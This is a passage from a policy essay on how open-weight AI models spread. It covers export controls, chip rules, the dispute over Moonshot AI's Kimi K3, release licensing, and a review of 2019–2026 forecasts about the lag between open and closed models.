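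If the leader releases the weights after six months, followers get a model that is still very useful, and the leader has some time for safety work. That time is less than six months, because the released model helps followers catch up faster. To take the six-month pause in Bostrom's example, the leader would have to withhold the weights for nine months.

If the release comes after three years, it is too late to threaten the leader. Hospitals and small firms gain a cheap, capable tool, and the followers' research becomes three times as fast, but the followers start behind by the equivalent of six years of ordinary progress. Before the release, everyone else could at most use the leader's systems, and the leader had time either to make those systems safe or to put itself beyond challenge.

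DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months. If a rival matched the leader's model as quickly and published its weights, the leader's lead would stop growing at eight months of ordinary progress, enough for a pause of less than three months. It would then make little difference whether the leader had planned to wait six months or three years. If the rival kept its model closed, two builders would be in a tight race, and everyone else would still be renting access to models.

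## What governments can control as models spread

A government that persuades one developer to keep a model closed gains only a few months if a rival then publishes an equivalent. To slow diffusion further, it has to act at other control points, where companies or officials can block or delay a model's spread to new users. The table lists these points in order, from the chips that train a model to the people who run it.

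| Control point | What it slows | Who must cooperate | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Replication, and running any copy at scale | Chip makers, cloud companies, countries with data centres | Rivals make or smuggle enough good chips |
| Training runs | Replication | Developers with large clusters, and their governments | Better algorithms bring the capability below the size that triggers oversight |
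| Laboratory security | Theft | The developer and its staff | A thief succeeds once, or somebody publishes an equal model |
| Access to outputs | Replication by distillation | Every leading closed provider and its resellers | An open model is good enough to serve as the teacher |
| Release decision | Open release | Every developer near the frontier, in every country | One of them publishes |
| Hosting | Downloads, and use of models too large for private hardware | Download sites and cloud companies | Copies circulate elsewhere, or the model fits on a home computer |
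| Use | Adoption, and some misuse | Employers, public agencies, police | Users are anonymous or abroad |

Until a developer decides to release a model, a government deals with a fairly small number of companies that own large clusters of chips. Afterwards, it has to deal with hosts and users all over the world.

Controls based on a fixed compute threshold can weaken even if nobody publishes anything. If the compute needed for a capability halves every nine months, as it did in image recognition, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations to train takes a tenth of that after two and a half years and can fall below the threshold. Open releases can weaken controls on closed models too. In January 2025 the United States introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the rule exempted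 open-weight models, along with any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight one. Each better open model, including a Chinese one, could therefore exempt more closed models. Tech Policy Press reports that the Commerce Department is not enforcing the rule.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

A government can act quickly against a closed model, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed. The order required a licence for access by any foreigner, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

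The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, notes that the department had consistently said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The order also affected the government's officially voluntary review of new models before release. HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary that review can be now that companies have seen the kind of order they could otherwise face.

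The administration was more cautious with Chinese developers. That same month, a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

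Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. The model came third on one independent index and second on another, although Moonshot AI acknowledged it trailed the most powerful closed models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to ComplexDiscovery. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Reports followed that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. This was a sharp change of tone from a year earlier, when Kratsios had suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *White House Official*).

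Even Moonshot AI's American competitors disagreed about how much K3 owed to distillation. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think distillation could explain away the model's performance.

On 24 July NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter against restrictions. They conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". For unlawful copying of closed models, they wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies rather than sweeping limits on distillation. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison,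 2026) reports that the letter had 235 corporate signatories by 2 August. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after publication and that Anthropic did not sign.

Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July as planned. The same day, Dario Amodei replied to the letter in a statement for Anthropic. He denied ever having advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed three measures instead:

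- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling and other ways around the controls.
- Deter industrial-scale distillation.
- Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Amodei's first two measures mainly address his fear that an authoritarian state will overtake the United States. The tests are for misuse and misalignment, and he says they would have to be global and include China to be effective.

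Amodei and the signatories agreed on more than their dispute suggested. Both opposed a ban, and both accepted targeted action against illicit distillation. They disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. In their letter, the signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits a product its maker can recall, but if harm is first demonstrated after a model's weights are public, the protections come too late for that model. The signatories do have a point that regulators should not assume closed models are safer, and Amodei's proposal addresses it by testing both open and closed models.

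By mid-October, the administration had neither put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It said these and other measures had cut how much reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, but had also lost it some revenue and disrupted legitimate customers. It urged other providers to do the same, since distillers would otherwise move to less protected services.

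If those figures are right, the models Chinese developers train during 2027 should begin to show how much those developers depend on distillation.

Congress concentrated on chips and government purchases. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. None of the three was yet law. One would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Another would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, and the third would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

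### A ban on use

According to CEPA, supporters of banning Chinese open models claim that the developers built them on stolen American technology and that the models endanger national security. A ban on business use would deny the developers some customers and influence but leave capability diffusion almost unchanged. It would also do very little about misuse because, as Amodei observes, the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

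A ban would also hurt defenders. Uren opposes one partly because Chinese open models are cheap and run on a company's own hardware, and because of Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2. The Atlantic Council adds that American start-ups and researchers regularly use open models, and it recommends regulating conduct rather than code.

Enforcement would also be difficult. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. A pending section of the Senate's defence bill illustrates the first two questions. It would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies and "derivative models" made from them by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. An honest contractor could probably say which model it started from, but a supplier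 that downloaded a stranger's merge of four models might not know what went into it. If a ban covered the whole economy, officials would have to trace the origins of thousands of models, many of them running on private machines.

A ban limited to government systems is easier to justify. Agencies have good reason to worry about hidden flaws in foreign models, and they can demand records from their suppliers. The proposed China FIREWALL Act would impose such a ban across the federal government, including on software built on restricted models. Its effect could extend well beyond government, because companies that sell to both public and private customers might drop Chinese models altogether.

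### Export controls on published weights

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The published file is a poor chokepoint because export controls require the exporter to know who is receiving something, and a public download has no list of recipients. Just Security argues that controls would force developers to verify their users' identities, which would destroy the open access that makes such models useful, and would do little about domestic misuse. The weights of Kimi K3 are also already outside the United States. The US government could order American sites to remove them, but foreign sites could still offer them.

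The June order worked only because Anthropic's models were closed. The same order to Moonshot AI about K3 would have had no effect after 27 July, even if the company had wanted to obey it.

The United States could enforce controls on American open releases before publication, but another article in Just Security warns that ending American open-weight development would probably push the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. Recent lags support the warning. The best open models are Chinese, so a complete halt to American open releases would not have changed the best model anyone could download in early December.

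### A licence to release

Under release licensing, a developer would need permission to publish the weights of a model above some level of capability. The requirement applies before the weights spread beyond government control, unlike a ban on use, and it still allows the release of safe models, which a ban on open models would not. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument that a ban on open models is a terrible idea, but that such models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

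American law may complicate licensing. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. In practice that could mean published criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal, none of which the secret letter of June included. These protections would also reassure small developers.

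The harder problem is that a national licence binds only developers within reach of the country's law, and the best open models come from outside the United States. One country's licensing could still prevent a release when its own developers are ahead, as OpenAI was with GPT-3. At present, an American licence would affect the world's access to dangerous capabilities only if China adopted similar licensing or American open models overtook China's.

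### Rented chips

The United States has acted more on chips than on any other control point. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid the ban on buying the most advanced American chips by renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many transactions with American-owned companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres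 have to identify any customers they serve in the restricted countries.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Chinese developers are losing access to both chips and the outputs of closed models. This could slow the release of new models by companies such as Moonshot AI.

Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. If Moonshot AI kept setting the open-weight record and each model trailed the frontier by 64 days at release, as K3.1 Pro did, the average lag would be about five months with a release every six months and about eight months with one a year. Less compute would probably also make each model weaker, which would lengthen the lag further. However, another developer could shorten it by releasing a stronger open-weight model in between.

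The rule can't affect models that are already public, and people may get around it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people smuggle computers with the company's chips into China, according to Faisal. The rule also doesn't prevent Chinese companies from running open models at home. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Alibaba and a Huawei-based platform had adapted their own chips to K3 by the day after its release. Chinese chips may be good enough to run models long before they are good enough to train the next frontier model. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership.

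### Beijing's choice

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so Beijing could stop the most important releases, but Webster explains that it would give up several benefits by doing so. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the high prices of American rivals. They also help start-ups attract investors and staff, and they let other companies serve users whom Chinese developers lack the chips to serve. American chip controls therefore slow Chinese companies' model development but also give them another reason to publish the models they have.

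China's leaders also want control. President Xi Jinping praised open source in his July speech, but ended with a warning to guard against loss of control. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China, and few people could run the hardware that the best models need without being noticed. AI hacking that threatens Chinese networks seems a more likely cause. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models become nearly as dangerous as Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release.

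So far, the Chinese government has not stopped developers from releasing open models, even though GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks unaided. Either officials accept more risk from hacking than many outsiders expected, or they have not yet settled on a limit. If they did stop future releases, open models would fall further behind closed ones until a developer in another country released an open model better than K3.1 Pro.

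### Keeping capabilities scarce or preparing for their spread

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known case for nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. It treats advanced chips rather like the material for nuclear weapons. Governments would track where the chips are, protect model weights from theft and make sure models have safeguards against misuse. For rival states, which can build their own models, it relies mainly on deterrence, including the threat to sabotage an AI project that endangers others. The tracking requirement in the defence bill would put part of this programme into law.

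Nonproliferation can succeed if a capability stays expensive and every developer that has it keeps the weights closed and secure. By the calculation in the account of cheap replication, a group with a thousandth of the leader's budget would need more than five years to afford the same training run. That delay would be valuable, but a single open release shortens it to the time the group needs to find hardware, so the strategy depends on the least cautious developer near the frontier. For automated hacking at the level of Mythos Preview, nonproliferation lasted about five months.

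Governments can instead accept that a capability will spread and use the lag before it does (the "adaptation buffer") to prepare. The International Center for Law & Economics proposes shifting attention from chips to the places where AI systems interact with the world, such as cloud services, identity checks and monitoring tools. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, propose combining better safeguards and new standards for open models with preparation across society.

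Preparation succeeds if defenders finish before attackers can get the capability, so the lag plus any earlier warning must be at least as long as the work takes. Four months is enough for a browser maker that ships fixes every week. But if a hospital needs three years to replace machines that no longer receive updates, a lag of eight months covers less than a quarter of that time. Any extra months gained from the chip rule would help many software companies but make little difference to that hospital.

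Biology is the case where current lags are too short for preparation alone. Vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation take years, and an open release could come within months of the first closed model able to help a novice make a pandemic weapon. Nonproliferation would have to hold until those defenses were ready, which it can't do without China. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on this may be possible, because China has as much reason as anyone to fear a pandemic. An agreement to test for this one ability before publishing weights would require much less of China than ending open release, but the United States and China would need to have it working before the first dangerous model was ready.

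## How forecasters' assumptions about openness changed, 2019 to 2026

An agreement to test models for a dangerous ability before publishing their weights has to be ready before the first open model has that ability, so governments need a rough forecast of when that will be. Forecasters have been predicting how AI models will spread since at least 2019, and most of their predictions are now old enough to check. They generally expected misuse too early, and they sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated the gap between open and closed models.

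### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and spam. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people could use the technology for disinformation once it matured, which he thought would take one or two years.

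OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give people time to discuss the consequences. But according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI was unsure before the announcement whether other laboratories would publish similar systems, or how quickly.

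By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University became the first to publish a full-size copy. According to *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019), the students had no previous experience with language models and reused much of the code from Grover, a similar model. The paper estimates that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. A student in Munich had also replicated GPT-2 and decided against publishing after talking to other researchers, but his decision made little difference once the Brown students had published their copy.

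Anyone could download a model of GPT-2's full size after about six months. OpenAI published its own weights in November, after nine months. One reason it gave was that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the half-size version already available, with average scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10.

The feared misuse had not appeared. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no sign that they were writing the code to do it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, so misuse was technically possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought, though they could not rule out secret work by states. The Brown students' copy had been public for over two months by then, which suggests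 that the model's limitations did more to prevent harm than OpenAI's caution.

Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's later reflection that someone can have the right idea about the future and still be unlikely to get the timing right. By 2024, training a GPT-2-class model cost around $20.

Some of OpenAI's earliest critics had expected a much more extreme form of diffusion. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained them to become a frontier developer. They did not yet know how much AI would depend on training and compute.

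Their assumption was roughly right for GPT-2, since two students could copy the model using the published method and donated computing. It failed a year later for GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train, about 90 times as much as the students' copy.

### Propaganda that did not arrive on time

Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" described the next five years in order. He predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would increase greatly, leading liberals and conservatives in the West to use separate sets of technology by 2026. That would require capable AI to reach rival political groups as well as the leading companies.

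His reason was partly political. Technology companies seemed to be on the left and using moderation to influence debate. He expected AI to make this moderation more effective, and the companies' opponents to respond by building their own platforms.

Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his earlier essay had basically been wrong about propaganda. Technology companies became less willing to use propaganda to take sides, and some began to support Donald Trump. He remains uncertain how much effect propaganda has had, because people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. The essay did much better on technology, correctly predicting the order and approximate timing of chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI agents.

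From 2023, anyone with suitable hardware could download a model that wrote far better than GPT-2, so a shortage of models cannot explain why the predicted propaganda did not appear. Political groups still needed a reason to use such models, a way to reach people and a way to tell whether the messages worked. Collier adds that developers have found it surprisingly hard to give models a partisan slant. Like OpenAI in 2019, Kokotajlo predicted what the technology would be able to do more accurately than how soon people would use it for harm.

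### Two opposite predictions about secrecy

In April 2023 a Google engineer argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors, and that open-source AI was overtaking both. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in May, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought the memo was genuine but also rejected its conclusions.

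*Google's Internal Memo* (Continuous Delivery 2.0) describes how outsiders improved Meta's LLaMA within weeks of its weights leaking. They could fine-tune it cheaply on consumer hardware using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. One of the resulting models, Vicuna, had only 13 billion weights but supposedly achieved more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

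Sernau was right that people outside the big companies could adapt models quickly and cheaply. But they were adapting a model that Meta had paid to train and that they could not have built themselves. The figure for Vicuna was also weak evidence, because it came from asking GPT-4 to grade answers to just 80 questions. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers from two models, closed models led by an enormous margin in 2023, according to Tunguz (2026). They were still ahead in December 2026, so the prediction that open source would overtake them has so far not come true.

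In *Situational Awareness*, published a year after the memo, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted the opposite. Leading companies had once published their methods, which made it easy for open-source projects to compete. Now that these companies were keeping their best ideas secret, he expected developers to diverge much more and open-source projects to have a much harder time competing.

Aschenbrenner was right about the secrecy, as OpenAI's handling of o1 showed in September 2024, but open models did not stop being competitive as he expected. Llama 3.1 405B came close to the frontier in July 2024, a month after his essay, and DeepSeek-R1 caught up with o1 in January 2025. The gap between open and closed models on private tests has grown since then, so he may yet prove partly right about the divergence.

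A more cautious prediction about China has proved more accurate. During the Biden administration, Jordan Schneider suggested on ChinaTalk that export controls might make China "a nation of GPU poors" by 2026 or 2027. He thought its companies might be forced onto a different development path and still end up only "a few months or years" behind. Chinese developers are short of compute, and their best models are months behind. Schneider's range was so wide that it was likely to prove right, but he recognised that a shortage of chips need not produce an equally large gap between models.

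### What *AI 2027* left out

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mentioned the Chinese theft in its summary of the scenario but not open models. Dickson (2025), in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, found the term "open source" only once in the scenario, as something activists talk about. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had thought about the subject a little but had very limited space.

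Leaving open models out of the scenario was a mistake for 2026. A reader who used it to plan for that year would have prepared for espionage but not for the public release of Kimi K3.

The forecasters' main assumption, that an intelligence explosion would make open models irrelevant, concerns a later period, so it cannot be scored yet. Kokotajlo also expected that nobody would use an open model to create a supervirus between 2025 and 2027, and no such case was known by December 2026.

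Dickson's forecast was closer to what happened, but his assumed lag of a year was longer than most lags that analysts measured in 2026. He correctly predicted that capable open models would keep appearing, but one of his main reasons was that Meta was "extremely ideologically committed" to publishing its models.

### The publishers kept changing

That commitment soon weakened. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. By February 2026, Lambert observed that all the open models people had discussed in the past year came from China, whereas before that the focus had almost always been Meta's Llama models. Dickson's conclusion held because other companies took Meta's place.

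OpenAI changed its policy on openness twice. In its 2018 charter, it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published, and its handling of GPT-2 was an early sign of this. It then kept the weights of GPT-3 and GPT-4 private. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a permissive licence. Willison called them "really good". A forecaster who treated OpenAI's 2020 policy as permanent would have been wrong about both OpenAI and the rest of the industry.

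Companies do not always control when a model's weights become public. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by offering a hosted service first. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

A forecaster needs to know how many developers near the frontier have a reason to publish their models, as well as what the most prominent one intends. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of publishing its next model. With one developer, the chance of an open release is 30%. With five independent developers, the chance of at least one open release is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, even though each developer will probably keep its model closed.

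The 30% figure is invented. The developers' decisions are also less independent than they look, because most of the leading open-weight developers answer to the Chinese government.

### A straight line to 3 December 2026

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, projected when open models would catch up with the frontier if the gap kept closing at a steady rate. Their lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026, roughly six months after Dborin wrote.

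Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the date very seriously and repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks. Open models' average lag across them was almost flat, at just under five months. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but the gap had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by Sebastian Raschka's measure. The straight-line projection was therefore about three months too optimistic about open models, and the flat average was almost two months too pessimistic. The comparison is rough because Raschka used a different index, though one from the same testing firm.

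Dborin's separate results help to explain why the line was a poor guide. Much of the narrowing came from coding, where open models had almost caught up. The lag also drops suddenly with each strong open release, and a straight line smooths out these drops, which a forecaster most needs to predict. Tunguz describes a similarly uneven pattern on Chatbot Arena, where open models stayed close to closed ones for nearly a year after R1, then fell further behind when stronger closed models arrived in 2026.

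### Why a constant gap is also risky

Other forecasters expected the lag of open models to stay about the same. In February 2026 Lambert thought that open models would most likely remain six to nine months behind. Alexander expected the six-month gap of the past several years to last. These predicted lags fit the results of the stricter tests of general ability but were longer than those measured by the public indexes.

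Lambert was surprised that the gap had not grown, because the three leading American companies had far more resources for research. Lambert asked whether this was because performance rises with the logarithm of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute added 10 points to a model's score, a company with ten times its rival's compute would be 10 points ahead however large the models they trained. Its lead would grow only if its compute advantage grew beyond tenfold.

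Even then, the lag in months would shrink if the frontier sped up. A constant lag therefore requires a balance between the followers' resources, what they can copy and how fast the frontier moves. The American rule on rented chips, better defences against distillation or a Chinese ban on open releases could upset that balance.

Lambert described what might make open models win, such as a hundredfold fall in training costs or a way to combine models trained by different groups. These are more useful to a scenario author than a trend line because people can watch for them. By December 2026, neither had brought open models level with the frontier.

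### Forecasts about Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview gave forecasters a more specific capability to predict in open models, the ability to build complete attacks unaided. The first open model with that ability, GLM-5.3, was released in August 2026, which bore out Lee Klarich's estimate that defenders had three to five months. That same month, Alexander reported that the AI industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, which was much too slow. Applying Alexander's general six-month gap to Mythos Preview would have given October 2026, and Lambert's range would have given October 2026 to January 2027, both later than the actual release.

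Whether open models have matched Mythos depends on whether the comparison is of hacking or general ability. GLM-5.3 was slightly behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index. On general ability, K3.1 Pro scored higher in November than any closed model released before September. A forecast that open models will "catch up with Mythos" can be scored only if it specifies which ability is being compared.

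### Equal scores and unequal usefulness

Forecasters have repeatedly treated similar benchmark scores as proof that two models are equally useful, as Sernau's memo did with Vicuna in 2023. Lambert warned in 2026 that an average score can hide a very poor result on a single test. Lambert also thinks the leading American companies better understand which abilities matter in practice.

Clark, who now works at Anthropic, describes a test from late 2026 on which scores on familiar tasks would have been a poor guide to performance. AI agents had to work with a simulator of a physical experiment that might contain errors they had not been told about, such as ignoring heat that escapes through the sides of a sample. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Some other Claude models recovered when given the most time to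 reason, but the open-weight models did not recover at any setting.

Open models used as agents were much further behind closed models at noticing such errors than they were on a general index. For a forecast about automated research, this kind of test is more informative than the date on which an open model reaches a closed model's average score.

A model with a lower score can also be more useful. Lambert notes that once an open model can do a particular task, it may do it at a fraction of the cost of the best closed model. A company that processes millions of routine documents may gain more from that saving than from a model that can also find errors in a physics simulator. Open models can therefore transform some kinds of work without ever reaching the frontier, and a forecast based only on when they will match closed models will miss this effect.
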